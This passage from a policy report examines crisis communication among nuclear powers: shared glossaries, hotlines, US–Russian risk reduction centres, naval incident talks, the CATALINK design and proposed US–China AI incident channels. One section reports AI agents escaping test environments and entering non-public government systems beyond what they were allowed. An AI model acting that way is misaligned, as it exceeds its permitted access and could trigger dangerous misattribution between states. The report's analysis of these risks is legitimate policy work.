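| AI malfunction | The machine's position, and whether it now obeys orders | Convincing proof that nobody ordered the act, or that the software will not repeat it |

Even a short code can mislead. If an American warning satellite stopped transmitting, Washington could truthfully send the preset message "No launch detected" even though it could not see part of the Pacific. Beijing might take the message as evidence that nobody had launched anything. A safer code would also indicate whether the sender's sensors were working, but a government whose satellite had stopped working would want to hide that.

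The link between the American and Russian risk reduction centres can also carry free text, including what the White House called "formal inquiries" about cyber incidents. The ambiguous American warning of October 2016 about election hacking was a message of this kind. A form might have made clear what had happened and what Washington wanted Moscow to stop, but it could hardly have explained what the United States would do if the hacking continued. One compromise would be to put the facts in fixed fields and leave one field for prose, so that translators would know where to take the most care.

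### Interests, and the uses of "very sorry"

Sceptics object that states disagree about interests rather than words, and they are often right. Beijing understood what Lloyd Austin wanted when it refused his call about the balloon in 2023. Shared definitions also could not settle whether an American threat to defend Taiwan is deterrence or compellence. Deterrence usually means preserving the status quo and compellence means changing it, but Washington and Beijing disagree about what the status quo is. Li makes the related point in The Diplomat that big conflicts grow out of small ones, so it may be impossible in practice to tell the two apart.

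A president who thinks China has alerted its nuclear forces, when it has moved only ships, has made a factual mistake that a shared definition could correct. He could make that mistake even if both governments badly wanted to avoid a war. Comparing definitions can also show where governments really disagree. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who took part in the AI talks, told China Daily that the point was "understanding why we define things differently".

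Some vagueness is intentional, and removing it could do harm. Ambassador Prueher's 2001 letter helped free the crew of an American spy plane partly because "very sorry" had no agreed meaning. Chinese official media used a phrase that readers could take as an apology, while Washington insisted that it had not apologised. If the two governments had needed to agree on a definition of "sorry" first, China might have held the crew on Hainan longer.

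UN diplomats avoid the dispute over whether information security includes content by calling their subject the "security of and in the use of" information and communications technologies. Governments that care about protecting networks can point to "of", and those that worry about content to "in the use of". The P5 also left themselves free to depart from the definitions in their agreed glossary, which has no legal status and whose foreword warns that "the meaning of these terms may differ in other contexts".

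Vagueness is most useful in statements about guilt and future intentions, where precision could force a leader to fight or to back down in public. It rarely helps when the question is where a missile will land. Agreeing on vague wording also takes time. American and Chinese diplomats spent days on the wording in 2001, and both sides knew why it was vague. A leader with ten minutes may not realise that a phrase is deliberately vague, and may assume the worst meaning.

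### Have glossaries changed what governments do?

There is very little evidence that shared definitions have prevented misreading. The National Academies mention reviews of the 2008 glossary's impact but give no results. Raymond Jeanloz, who chaired the American scientists' committee, told Physics Today that the process was "enormously useful" because the discussions helped his side better understand ambiguities in translation. This participant's account of what the group learned doesn't show that a definition ever changed a decision in a crisis.

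The later history of *weishe* is discouraging. The 2008 glossary gives the word a narrow meaning, and a senior researcher from the Chinese military's armaments department supervised the Chinese review of it. Three years later, the military's dictionary defined a strategy of *weishe* as displaying or threatening force to make an opponent submit, and the 2020 textbook also uses the broad sense. The military had no duty to follow a glossary written by scientists, but Washington would have to interpret its officers' messages.

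It is too early to judge the AI glossaries. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in May 2026 to start a government dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), so the glossaries may soon have an official use. In a crisis, the translators on duty at a hotline need such definitions most, but it is unclear whether they use any of these glossaries.

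## What habits of dialogue keep a channel usable?

A shared glossary helps in a crisis only if the people on duty are used to talking to each other. *From Stockholm to Islamabad*, an essay published in summer 2025 by the Canadian peace institute Project Ploughshares, argues more broadly that resilience depends on "institutionalized habits of dialogue", shared ways of assessing risk and common vocabularies, as well as hotlines and formal agreements. The essay warns that governments are rapidly losing these habits.

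The essay reflects on two conferences, one in Stockholm about satellites and nuclear weapons and one in Islamabad about deterrence, but does not test its claim. Several military routines have lasted long enough to provide a rough test. If habits matter, these routines should continue when relations collapse. An official who urgently needs the channel should also get a useful answer, which a routine's survival does not guarantee.

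### A test message every two hours

The American and Russian risk reduction centres have the busiest routine. The American centre is a windowless room in the State Department where a handful of officers work in three eight-hour shifts. According to the State Department's *NRRC Watch Center*, the agreement with Moscow requires one of them to be qualified in Russian, and they follow written procedures for processing each notice. They translate incoming messages immediately and pass them to the agencies that need them. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) reports that operators in the two capitals also test the line every two hours. In 2023, TIME described the messages as a mix of Russian and uneven English.

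The two centres exchanged 1,800 messages in 1988. By 1997 the American one was handling 15,000 notices a year, according to FAS, though many of those came from other countries under agreements on conventional forces and chemical weapons. The director of the American centre gave Gottemoeller and Zhukov more recent figures, which include these for New START:

| Year | Notices from Russia | Notices to Russia |
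|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,035 | 1,172 |
| 2018 | 941 | 1,479 |
| 2019 | 854 | 1,514 |
| 2020 | 825 | 1,295 |
| 2021 | 677 | 1,027 |
| 2022 | 891 | 1,182 |

Traffic rose in 2022, the year Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It collapsed only after Russia suspended New START in February 2023, and American officials told TIME they expected Russia's notices to fall to less than a tenth of their 2019 level. The channel tests continued as before. At 12 a day, there are about 4,400 tests a year, more than four times the number of notices Russia sent under the treaty in 2017.

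The operators have therefore lost little practice. The rest of the government has probably lost much more, because a test message stops at the operator's desk, while a notice about a bomber must reach the people who track bombers. That step failed in Moscow before the Norwegian rocket launch of 1995.

The centres can also carry messages that no treaty requires. On 11 September 2001 Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, used the line to tell Moscow that American forces had moved to DEFCON 3, a raised level of alert, and that this was "not directed at Russia". The Russian centre is in the defence ministry, so the message went to the organisation most likely to be alarmed by the alert. TIME must be exaggerating when it calls this the only line to Moscow still working after the attack on the Pentagon, since Condoleezza Rice spoke to President Putin by telephone that day.

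Gottemoeller and Zhukov believe the centres have reduced the risk of misunderstanding, but concede there is little public evidence of cause and effect. Gottemoeller was the chief American negotiator of New START, which relied on the centres, so she knows them well but is not a neutral judge.

The centres do less than some of their early supporters wanted. In 1983 a working group led by Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed that they should also discuss nuclear doctrine and keep the two governments in contact during a nuclear terrorism incident. According to CIA reports from the negotiations, the Soviet delegation insisted on limiting the centres to nuclear matters, though some commentators blamed the Reagan administration for the narrower result. The narrow role may have helped the centres last, because officers who only forward agreed notices have little to quarrel about.

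The American centre was still working around the clock in December 2024, according to *INSS visits National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center* (Gamberini, 2024). The Congressional Research Service reports that a bill before Congress would give the centre a basis in law.

### Yearly complaints between navies

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships bumped one another, and ships and aircraft made threatening moves at close range. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. After two rounds of negotiation, Warner, then secretary of the navy, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the incidents-at-sea agreement in Moscow in May 1972, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

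The U.S.–Soviet incidents-at-sea agreement requires ships to take steps to avoid collisions and to stay out of the other navy's formations. Crews may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights at them. The encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* adds that the United States insisted on leaving out encounters between submarines.

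Delegations from the two navies meet once a year to review the past year's incidents. They take turns hosting and keep the details private. These reviews can also improve the rules. According to Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?*, the committee that the two navies set up to review the agreement produced a protocol to it.

The usually cited American figures show serious incidents falling from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 in the year to June 1983. The fall is impressive because the Soviet navy was operating more widely by then and relations were bad. But the count depends on what the US Navy called serious, and nobody can separate the effect of the yearly meetings from the effect of the rules. The agreement also did not apply in Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea, where two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in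 February 1988.

The reviews continued after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, even though Washington had suspended most military cooperation. At the June 2016 meeting in Naples, the American side complained about Russian aircraft and ships coming too close. Admiral John Richardson, the head of the US Navy, said his side wanted to tell the Russians "that that type of behavior is just not helpful", Stars and Stripes (2016) reported. But in *Trust Began with a Lie*, the naval historian Winkler (2016) called that spring's encounters "rare hiccups" in a 44-year-old accord.

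The encounters continued despite the complaints. U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA* (2017) and the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement* (2018) describe Russian interceptions of American aircraft as typical subjects of the talks. The U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2019 Statement* (2019) refers instead to interceptions of "each other's aircraft", perhaps because the two sides had found a wording they could both accept.

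The pandemic prevented a review in 2020, and the navies met again in Moscow on 25 May 2021 (U.S. Navy, *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow*, 2021). Neither navy seems to have announced a review since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. If the reviews have stopped, captains still have the rules, but their superiors no longer meet each year to argue about them.

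### The maritime talks that Beijing can cancel

The American and Chinese militaries have had something similar since 1998, when they signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. Its American negotiators avoided the phrase "incidents at sea" because it recalled the Cold War, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. They still copied much of the 1972 agreement, including the yearly meetings and private discussions, but left out the special signals that American and Soviet captains could use to tell each other their intentions. Pacific navies later drew up a code that filled this gap.

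The two sides have since agreed to assess the past year's incidents at these meetings. Eurasia Review suggests that they could also discuss what each means by law-of-the-sea phrases such as "due regard" and "peaceful purposes". Washington and Beijing interpret these phrases differently, and their captains act on those interpretations. This would combine a regular meeting with the kind of work on definitions that Ploughshares recommends.

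But China has repeatedly called off military contacts to express displeasure. It suspended military exchanges in January 2010 over American arms sales to Taiwan. In August 2022 it cancelled the maritime talks as part of its protest over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. They resumed in Hawaii in April 2024, and the two militaries met again in November 2026. The Americans want the talks most for a crisis over Taiwan, but the talks can't help much then if China cancels them.

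Some American specialists have opposed offering China a full incidents-at-sea agreement. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* argues that existing rules are enough and that a Soviet-style agreement would suggest that China's navy was equal to America's. That comparison is dated, since China now has more warships than the United States. The article also notes that the 1972 agreement gave the Soviet navy prestige and a relationship with the Americans that the Soviet army did not have. This is a good argument against the article's own conclusion, because an admiral who gains standing from a meeting has a reason to defend it when politicians want to cancel it.

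The Chinese system is also capable of routine exchange. Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe agreements that China made in 1996 and 1997 with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan. The agreements limit exercises and forces near the border and require a yearly exchange of data and four inspections a year. But China agreed to this with neighbours it was trying to befriend, which is easier than agreeing to it with a rival.

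### Tuesday calls between India and Pakistan

The Indian and Pakistani directorates of military operations decided in December 1990 to use their hotline every week. Staff officers usually make the Tuesday call, and the directors general speak when a matter requires someone of their rank. They mostly discuss firing across the Line of Control, people who have strayed over it, and construction too close to it.

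The calls continued in the spring of 2025. A week after the attack in Kashmir that led to that year's fighting, India used the regular call to complain about Pakistani firing. The calls did not get Pakistan to listen to India's explanation of its strikes, but the generals already knew whom to call when they had to arrange the ceasefire.

The best evidence that the calls can produce results is from February 2021, when the two directors general announced that they would strictly observe an old ceasefire along the Line of Control. India counted more than 5,000 violations in 2020 and only a handful in the rest of 2021. The calls do not explain all of this drop, since senior security officials had reportedly prepared for the announcement in secret, and the same weekly calls had failed to stop the firing in 2020. The calls worked once the two governments wanted quiet, and they then gave the armies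 a way to keep small incidents from disrupting it.

### Which routines outlast a rupture

The table adds three sets of diplomatic talks to the military routines.

| Routine | Who takes part | What happened in political ruptures |
|---|---|---|
| US–Russian risk reduction centres | Duty officers, every two hours | Tests continued after 2022; most notices stopped in 2023 |
| US–Russian incidents-at-sea reviews | Naval delegations, yearly | Continued after Crimea; no review announced since the 2022 invasion |
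| US–Chinese maritime talks | Military delegations, yearly in principle | China cancelled them in 2022; they resumed in 2024 |
| Indian–Pakistani operations calls | Staff officers, weekly | Continued in 2025, though Pakistan refused one explanation |
| US–Russian strategic stability dialogue | Senior officials; three meetings under President Biden | The United States broke it off after the invasion |
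| US–Chinese nuclear arms control talks | Senior officials; one meeting in November 2023 | China declined a second, citing American arms for Taiwan |
| Talks among the five NPT nuclear powers | Officials of varying rank, infrequently | Still meeting in October 2026 |

The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) describes the two broken-off dialogues. These details show that Washington also withdraws from talks to punish an adversary, so China's behaviour differs from Washington's more in degree than in kind.

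The routines that survived best need no fresh decision. Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe the notices between the centres as "in essence preauthorized", meaning that nobody senior has to approve each one. A yearly meeting needs a delegation, an invitation and usually a press release, and a minister can refuse any of them. Cancelling is also an easy way to send a signal, because the other side notices at once and the harm, if any, comes later. Moscow could not send the same signal by no longer answering the State Department's duty officers, because hardly anyone would notice.

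Soldiers' own needs also help keep a channel usable. If the Indian and Pakistani officers stopped talking, troops on both sides of the Line of Control could suffer for it the same week. American and Russian captains have a similar interest in avoiding collisions. Chinese officers have less interest in this as long as their leaders want the crews of American ships and aircraft to feel uneasy near China.

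Governments may simply keep the routines that commit them to the least, in which case a routine's survival shows only that it is harmless. Test messages between the American and Russian centres have not restrained Russian nuclear threats over Ukraine, though Gottemoeller and Zhukov reply that the centres were never meant to deal with deliberate threats. Still, the operators have kept answering despite terrible relations since 2022, which is evidence against the idea that such habits are just a by-product of good relations.

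### Names, authority and practice

David Helvey, a former senior Pentagon official for Asia, told a workshop in Geneva in February 2026 that bilateral hotlines depend on authority delegated in advance, trust and both sides having an interest in answering. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's summary of his point, even the most robust military line will fail if nobody has an existing relationship with the other side or permission to speak.

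Familiarity helps a listener judge what is unusual. An Indian officer who has heard his counterpart complain every Tuesday can tell a routine protest from real alarm, while a stranger would have to guess. Officers change jobs every few years, but a weekly call can continue because each new officer takes over the routine. At a yearly meeting, the two delegations may never have met before.

Giving officers the authority to respond is harder, especially in Beijing. Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe China's government as unused to routine communications without constant supervision from above. They hope that experience with harmless notices would make it more comfortable, and they note that China's own working paper of August 2023 put preventing crises before controlling them. A government nervous about delegation could begin by authorising its officers only for small tasks, such as confirming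 that a message had arrived and promising an answer by a certain hour. Even that would have greatly helped Ambassador Prueher, who spent half a day in 2001 looking for someone in Beijing to talk to.

The two-hourly tests give the operators practice, but the adviser who has to brief the president and the president who has to answer need it too. Gottemoeller and Zhukov suggest that Washington and Moscow hold crisis communication exercises and let the other nuclear powers watch. Such an exercise could reveal, for example, that a message marked urgent is delayed for an hour because somebody has to approve the translation.

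Technical experts can settle questions that diplomats can only pass on. A naval officer can tell whether another ship's turn was dangerous, and a satellite engineer can judge whether a failure looks like a fault. American and Russian specialists have met in recent years solely to modernise the link between their centres, and some Russian experts have suggested using those talks for wider consultations. The American side may have fewer specialists to send. The Federation of American Scientists writes that funding cuts at the State Department, the nuclear security agency and the office that coordinates American intelligence have reduced the capacity to carry out a successor to New START, which would need many of the same people.

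The languages its staff can work in also limit a crisis centre. The U.S. State Department's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Center* lists English, Russian, German, French, Spanish and Italian as the American centre's working languages in 2020, but not Chinese. By 2023 the centre was experimenting with machine translation in case it one day needed more languages than it could staff around the clock, TIME reported.

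### Fail-safe talks in Beijing

When officials stop meeting, people outside government can sometimes keep talking. Track 1.5 talks include both officials and outside experts, while track 2 talks include only outside experts. On 9 and 10 November 2026, American and Chinese experts and former officials met in Beijing for the third round of a track 2 dialogue on nuclear fail-safe reviews. The Nuclear Threat Initiative organised it with the Chinese think tank Grandview Institution and the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (NTI, 2026).

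In a fail-safe review, a state periodically examines its whole nuclear force for weaknesses that could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use, and fixes them. Reviewers might ask whether a single relay station carries several supposedly independent warning lines, as one did in 1961, or whether a technician could load a training tape into a live warning system by mistake. The United States held such a review in the early 1990s under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the UN, and Congress ordered another in December 2021.

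Christine Wormuth, a former secretary of the US Army who now runs NTI, led the American group in Beijing, which included Rebecca Hersman, who had warned of "wormhole" escalation. The participants worked on principles for conducting the reviews, discussed how to persuade governments to hold them, and compared views on the new risks AI might bring. They took part in their personal capacities, so nothing they agreed binds either government. NTI has not published the principles or named the Chinese participants.

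A few days later, *STRATDELA Issue 47 (semi-special)* (STRATDELA Newsletter, 2026) expressed doubt that any country would be open about how it commands its nuclear forces, and predicted that slogans about AI would cause more irritation than relief. The first point is a serious objection to any exchange of findings, since a list of weaknesses would help an attacker. It is a weaker objection to the reviews themselves, because each state can conduct its own in secret and tell the others only that it has done so.

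The talks could still help a crisis channel. If Chinese experts have spent several meetings discussing how an American launch might happen by mistake, they will be more willing to consider that explanation when Washington offers it. This would help only if their government asked them and believed them. An American president could also claim an accident more credibly if the country was known to look for its own faults.

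Unofficial talks can prepare a proposal for governments to adopt. Members of Congress first proposed a risk reduction centre in 1982, five years before the superpowers agreed on one. Ploughshares hopes that people outside government can take on more of this work, including back-channel diplomacy during a crisis, but the record supports a more modest role. In a fast crisis, an unofficial expert still has to find an official who will take the call.

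### Two sentences from Shenzhen

At the Shenzhen summit on 19 November 2026, the three largest nuclear powers promised to talk. The *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), which Xinhua published in full, has four numbered points. The first three are about UN reform, petroleum products and the International Criminal Court. The fourth, two sentences long, repeats the 1985 statement about nuclear war and commits the three countries to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on "preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons".

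The declaration does not set a level or an agenda for the dialogue, or mention hotlines, launch notices or AI. The day before the summit, NTI's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) listed possible results, including better crisis channels and talks on launch notices between Washington and Beijing, and fail-safe reviews in all three countries. It advised modest expectations and said that a commitment by the leaders, with clear orders to begin expert dialogues, would be significant. The leaders made the commitment but have not published any orders.

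Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, called the promise "useful but woefully insufficient". He notes in the association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the three countries already discuss nuclear matters with Britain and France in the P5 process, which has run since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. That record is a fair warning about what regular meetings can achieve. But Kimball is judging the talks by whether they reduce arsenals, and talks that fail to do so could still teach officials whom to call.

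The P5 process is not a very good place to learn these habits either. The Arms Control Association reported in November that the participants meet infrequently and are sometimes deputy ministers, sometimes technical experts. In the same week as some of their October talks in New York, an American official publicly accused China and Russia of secret nuclear tests, in a presentation that several diplomats described as confrontational. Talks among the three countries could suffer from the same quarrels, although the negotiators might have the advantage of instructions directly from their presidents.

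In his statement before the Shenzhen meeting, President Xi did not repeat China's usual position that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before China will join arms control talks. The omission is hopeful, though he may have left the condition out only for the occasion.

Moscow has since sent mixed messages. On 20 November, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said there were no grounds to expect a formal dialogue on nuclear arms control, either with Washington alone or among the three countries, Kommersant reported. He added that the leaders' meeting might bring detailed work closer. Five days later, Putin's foreign policy aide Yuri Ushakov said the three foreign ministries would keep working on what the presidents had discussed and might return to nuclear risks, according to the Russian news site Life.ru. The two statements are compatible if Ryabkov was ruling out weapons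 negotiations and Ushakov meant something less formal. By early December, none of the three governments had apparently announced a first meeting.

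## Could new channels do better?

CATALINK is a design for a last-resort hotline that all nine nuclear-armed states could share. No existing hotline includes all nine. The idea came out of a workshop that the Institute for Security and Technology held at Stanford University in 2019. Other reformers have narrower aims, such as a channel between Washington and Beijing for accidents involving AI, an agreement between governments on rules for existing lines, or a risk reduction centre for more than two countries.

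### A message from Islamabad to New Delhi

Suppose Pakistan's prime minister wants to tell his Indian counterpart that a missile launch was an accident, but the ordinary lines between them have failed. He types a message into a Puck, a handheld device that only sends and receives short texts. The Puck encrypts the message with a key that it shares with the Indian Puck. For this to work, officials from the two countries must already have met to exchange the key, a string of characters that each side enters by hand, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *About CATALINK*.

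The Puck passes the encrypted message to the Broker, a unit that chooses its route and can switch between satellites, commercial networks, optical fibre and high- or low-frequency radio. If all of these fail, the Broker falls back on the Resilient Omni Frequency Crisis Communications System (ROCCS), a mesh network. Each station in the mesh passes the message to any other station it can reach, so the message can travel around a gap, but the stations cannot read it. The Broker in New Delhi hands the message to the Indian Puck, which decrypts it.

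The institute expects delivery within minutes, which seems realistic for text. A 100-word message has about 600 characters, or 4,800 bits. It takes 64 seconds to send at 75 bits a second, a very slow rate that military radios use in bad conditions. If five stations relay the message and each waits to receive all of it before sending it on, it is sent six times and arrives in about 6.4 minutes. A voice call would be impossible at that rate.

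A leader could message one counterpart or several at once. During a launch against North Korea, Washington could send Moscow and Beijing the same message at the same time, which it cannot do on today's separate lines. But connecting every pair of the nine nuclear-armed states would take 36 key exchanges. One would be between Israel and Pakistan, which have no diplomatic relations, so a third country would probably have to host it.

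Exchanging keys by hand also means CATALINK would not need public-key methods for that step. This advantage has looked larger since AI companies announced weaknesses in some internet cryptography in December 2026.

### Code without a network

So far, CATALINK consists mostly of a design and some software. Eric Grosse, a former vice-president for security engineering at Google, helped write the Puck's code, which anyone can inspect online. The institute plans to use formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that a program meets its specification, and says it will later invite teams from around the world to try to break into the system.

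The institute calls ROCCS "permanently active", but there is no public sign that anyone has built it. No nuclear-armed state has publicly adopted any part of CATALINK either. The institute's exercise in Geneva in February 2026 tested how people behave when their lines fail, which is useful but provides little evidence of whether the equipment would work.

The Swiss and German foreign ministries fund the project and support it politically, and experts contribute their time. Under the plan, the institute would hand over a blueprint and each state would build its own Pucks and Broker. Most of the cost and nearly all of the diplomacy are therefore still to come, especially for ROCCS, which the participating states would have to own and maintain together.

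The design also has weak points. Every route out of a capital runs through the Broker, so its failure would cut off all of them at once. If all nine states ran the same code, one mistake would affect them all. The institute's answer is to keep the code "radically simple", so that users can know what every line does.

### The AI dialogue that met during trade talks

Governments have made more progress on the channel for AI incidents than on CATALINK. When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to start government talks on AI. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said that within four to eight weeks the two countries would begin discussing a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

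The talks apparently took longer to arrange. On 24 September a spokesman for China's commerce ministry said that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI during a recent round of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first only under the new arrangement, because officials from both countries had already discussed AI once in Geneva under President Biden. Trade negotiators can reach senior economic officials quickly, but they are an odd choice to discuss nuclear-armed forces.

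Later that week, during President Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their almost identical sentences about it side by side. The White House promised a channel for "SI incidents", short for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text has "AI incidents". The difference is harmless if the two terms mean the same thing, but an American official might read "SI" as covering only the most advanced models and see no need to report a mistake by an ordinary drone's software.

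The two leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted the United States to keep its lead.

The US and Chinese governments planned another round of AI talks for November. On 10 November Bessent said the summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. A week later, neither government had announced a date for the talks. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert.

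When the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for more coordination on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xinhua, 2026), the Chinese account of the meeting, does not mention the channel or a second round. By early December, neither government seems to have reported that the November talks took place. The leaders may return to the subject at the G20 summit in Miami later in December, but *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes new friction over American limits on AI chips and a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy.

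### An AI agent in Australia's health statistics

In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Anthropic also disclosed in 2026 that its AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems, Reuters reported in December.

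Australia is an American ally, and the target was a set of statistics. If the same kind of agent had broken into a Chinese ground station for early-warning satellites, Chinese defenders would have seen a fast and skilful intruder working from American servers, and might reasonably have suspected American intelligence. A criminal with a stolen model, or a company that had lost track of its own experiment, could have left much the same traces.

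The American official who took Beijing's call might not know which explanation was right. The company would have the best evidence, since its records should show what it had told the agent to do and when the agent exceeded those instructions. The official would need to know which company to ask and be able to reach it at night. The official might at first reply only that Washington was checking and would write again within the hour.

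Even a full explanation would be hard to prove, since a government that had ordered the intrusion could doctor the records. If Washington announced that the activity would stop at a certain minute and it did, Beijing would know that the Americans could control the agent, but not whether they had sent it. That question would be less urgent once the intrusion was over.

### Two versions of an AI incident line

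Proposals for such a line attracted attention just before Xi's visit. A Reuters story of 17 September, which ran in The Jerusalem Post as *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*, attributes several of them to American and Chinese security experts. They come from recommendations published the week before by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai. Both belong to the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue that also produced the AI glossaries.

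Sisson proposed that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Jiang proposed a ban on autonomous attacks on nuclear command systems, a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents. He worried that one country's defensive software might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. The "minutes" in the headline describe such a scenario. No real incident has yet shown how long the two governments would have.

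*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* describes a different line. Karson and Koh of IAPS, an AI policy research group, wrote it soon after the May summit.

| | Karson and Koh | Jiang |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Civilian agencies | The two militaries |
| What triggers a message | An AI event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response | AI activity that the other side might mistake for an attack |
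| What the message contains | Technical facts, with no attribution | Whether the operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation |

Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department could run the American end of the line because it already runs the nuclear risk reduction centre. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main contact with AI companies, would supply the expertise. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI and reviews models before release. Messages would be voluntary and follow an agreed template. The two sides would also exchange routine messages to keep staff in practice.

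Karson and Koh's threshold for reporting seems too high for the most dangerous case. An agent that was only reading data in a nuclear warning network would not yet endanger anyone, so neither side would have to mention it. They also want to leave clearly hostile acts by states to other channels. That makes sense once everyone knows who was responsible, but in the first hours the victim would be calling to find out who it was.

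Their rule against attribution has a better justification. Officials who had to accuse each other would soon stop using the line. The two versions could be combined if each government spoke only about its own systems. A message such as "This agent is ours, and we are stopping it" would provide technical information and also answer the question Beijing cares about most.

Any such line depends on companies reporting incidents to their own governments. Karson and Koh admit that neither country has good arrangements for this. They would start negotiations anyway, because AI is advancing quickly and negotiations take time. But an official with poor information could give false reassurance, so the first messages should probably promise very little.

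### Rules for the lines that exist

Governments could improve their hotlines without buying equipment. The 1963 memorandum does not oblige Washington or Moscow to use their line, and it sets no strict procedure for doing so. Taylor and Bean think these gaps were probably a compromise, since some people worried that a hotline would weaken deterrence.

The table shows four possible rules and a past case that each might have changed.

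| Rule | Past case | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who can take a message is on duty at all hours and confirms receipt | The half day in 2001 when nobody in Beijing would talk to the American ambassador | A government can confirm receipt and then stay silent |
| Every military line has an interpreter | The night call about al-Tanf in 2017 | It costs money and needs rare skills |
| Nobody makes threats on working-level lines | Russian calls in Syria | A warning and a threat may use the same words |
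| Nobody suspends a line in protest | China's suspension of military contacts in 2022 | Governments would give up a cheap way to show anger |

Constant staffing is the easiest of these to verify, because the other side can call at any hour and see whether someone answers. A complete ban on threats would be much harder to apply, and not obviously desirable. In 1967 Johnson learned from Kosygin's threat how much Syria mattered to Moscow. During the 1971 war between India and Pakistan, American officials used the hotline to "keep up the pressure" on the Soviets, a use that Miller says its creators did not have in mind.

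A narrower rule would let leaders make threats but ban threats on the lines that officers use to prevent collisions. An officer who received a warning about an air strike would then have less reason to suspect that it was a threat. The rule would have done little to stop the Russian commanders in Syria, who could have described their demands as safety notices, but it would have given the Americans a specific rule to cite when they complained.

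### One centre for several countries

States without nuclear weapons have often asked the nuclear powers for more hotlines and risk reduction centres. A multilateral centre could be a single building with staff from each country, like the joint centre that the United States and Russia planned in 2000 for Moscow but never opened. It could also be a network of national centres that all receive the same notices. A network would require much less trust, and part of one already exists. The United States, Russia, Britain and France belong to the communications network of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which carries notices about conventional forces to dozens of countries.

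Launch notices would be the natural place to start. Before its missile test of July 2026, China notified several countries separately and gave some of them more warning than others. A shared network would send everyone the same notice at the same time. China would object, perhaps because it could no longer choose whom to tell and how early.

A centre could also grow in stages. Taylor and Bean describe a proposal by another researcher, Hannah, for a "hotline-plus" between India and Pakistan. It would start as a secure, 24-hour link between the two nuclear command organisations. If both governments found that tolerable, they could add missile notices and a yearly data exchange.

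The Shenzhen declaration gives the three largest nuclear powers an occasion to discuss such a network, though it doesn't mention one. The five nuclear powers in the Non-Proliferation Treaty could not agree on American proposals that they exchange launch notices and communicate in crises. Adding India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea would make agreement even harder.

### Would shared equipment help spies?

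A government may suspect that any device it shares with an adversary is a listening device. To address this, CATALINK's designers would have each state buy components from suppliers it trusts and assemble its own machines from the published design. No state would need to accept a device from Washington, which matters because the institute advertises its "deep ties to Washington, D.C.".

The institute's model is the public competition that produced the AES cipher. The American government invited designs from anywhere, cryptographers around the world attacked them for several years, and a Belgian design won. A similar process could reassure Russia and China that the Puck has no hidden flaw, though it couldn't guarantee that a government had assembled its own copy properly.

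ROCCS is harder to defend against this objection because states would share the system. Operators at a station in China could not read an American message, but they might notice when one passed through. In a crisis, a sudden burst of messages between Washington and Moscow would be useful intelligence.

Governments would use the AI line to share information rather than equipment. A detailed incident report could reveal how capable a model was and where its defences were weak. Some supporters of the government talks count this as a benefit. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials see the talks as a way to learn about China's progress and vulnerabilities. That argument may persuade Congress, but it may also make Chinese officials wary of sharing information. To address this problem, Karson and Koh propose keeping the messages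 voluntary and limited to the incident itself. Kyle Chan of Brookings likewise suggests starting with non-sensitive technical information.

Rules for existing hotlines would add almost no risk of espionage. A centre that only forwarded notices would add little risk, but one where officers from different countries worked side by side would worry every security service involved.

### Would anyone answer?

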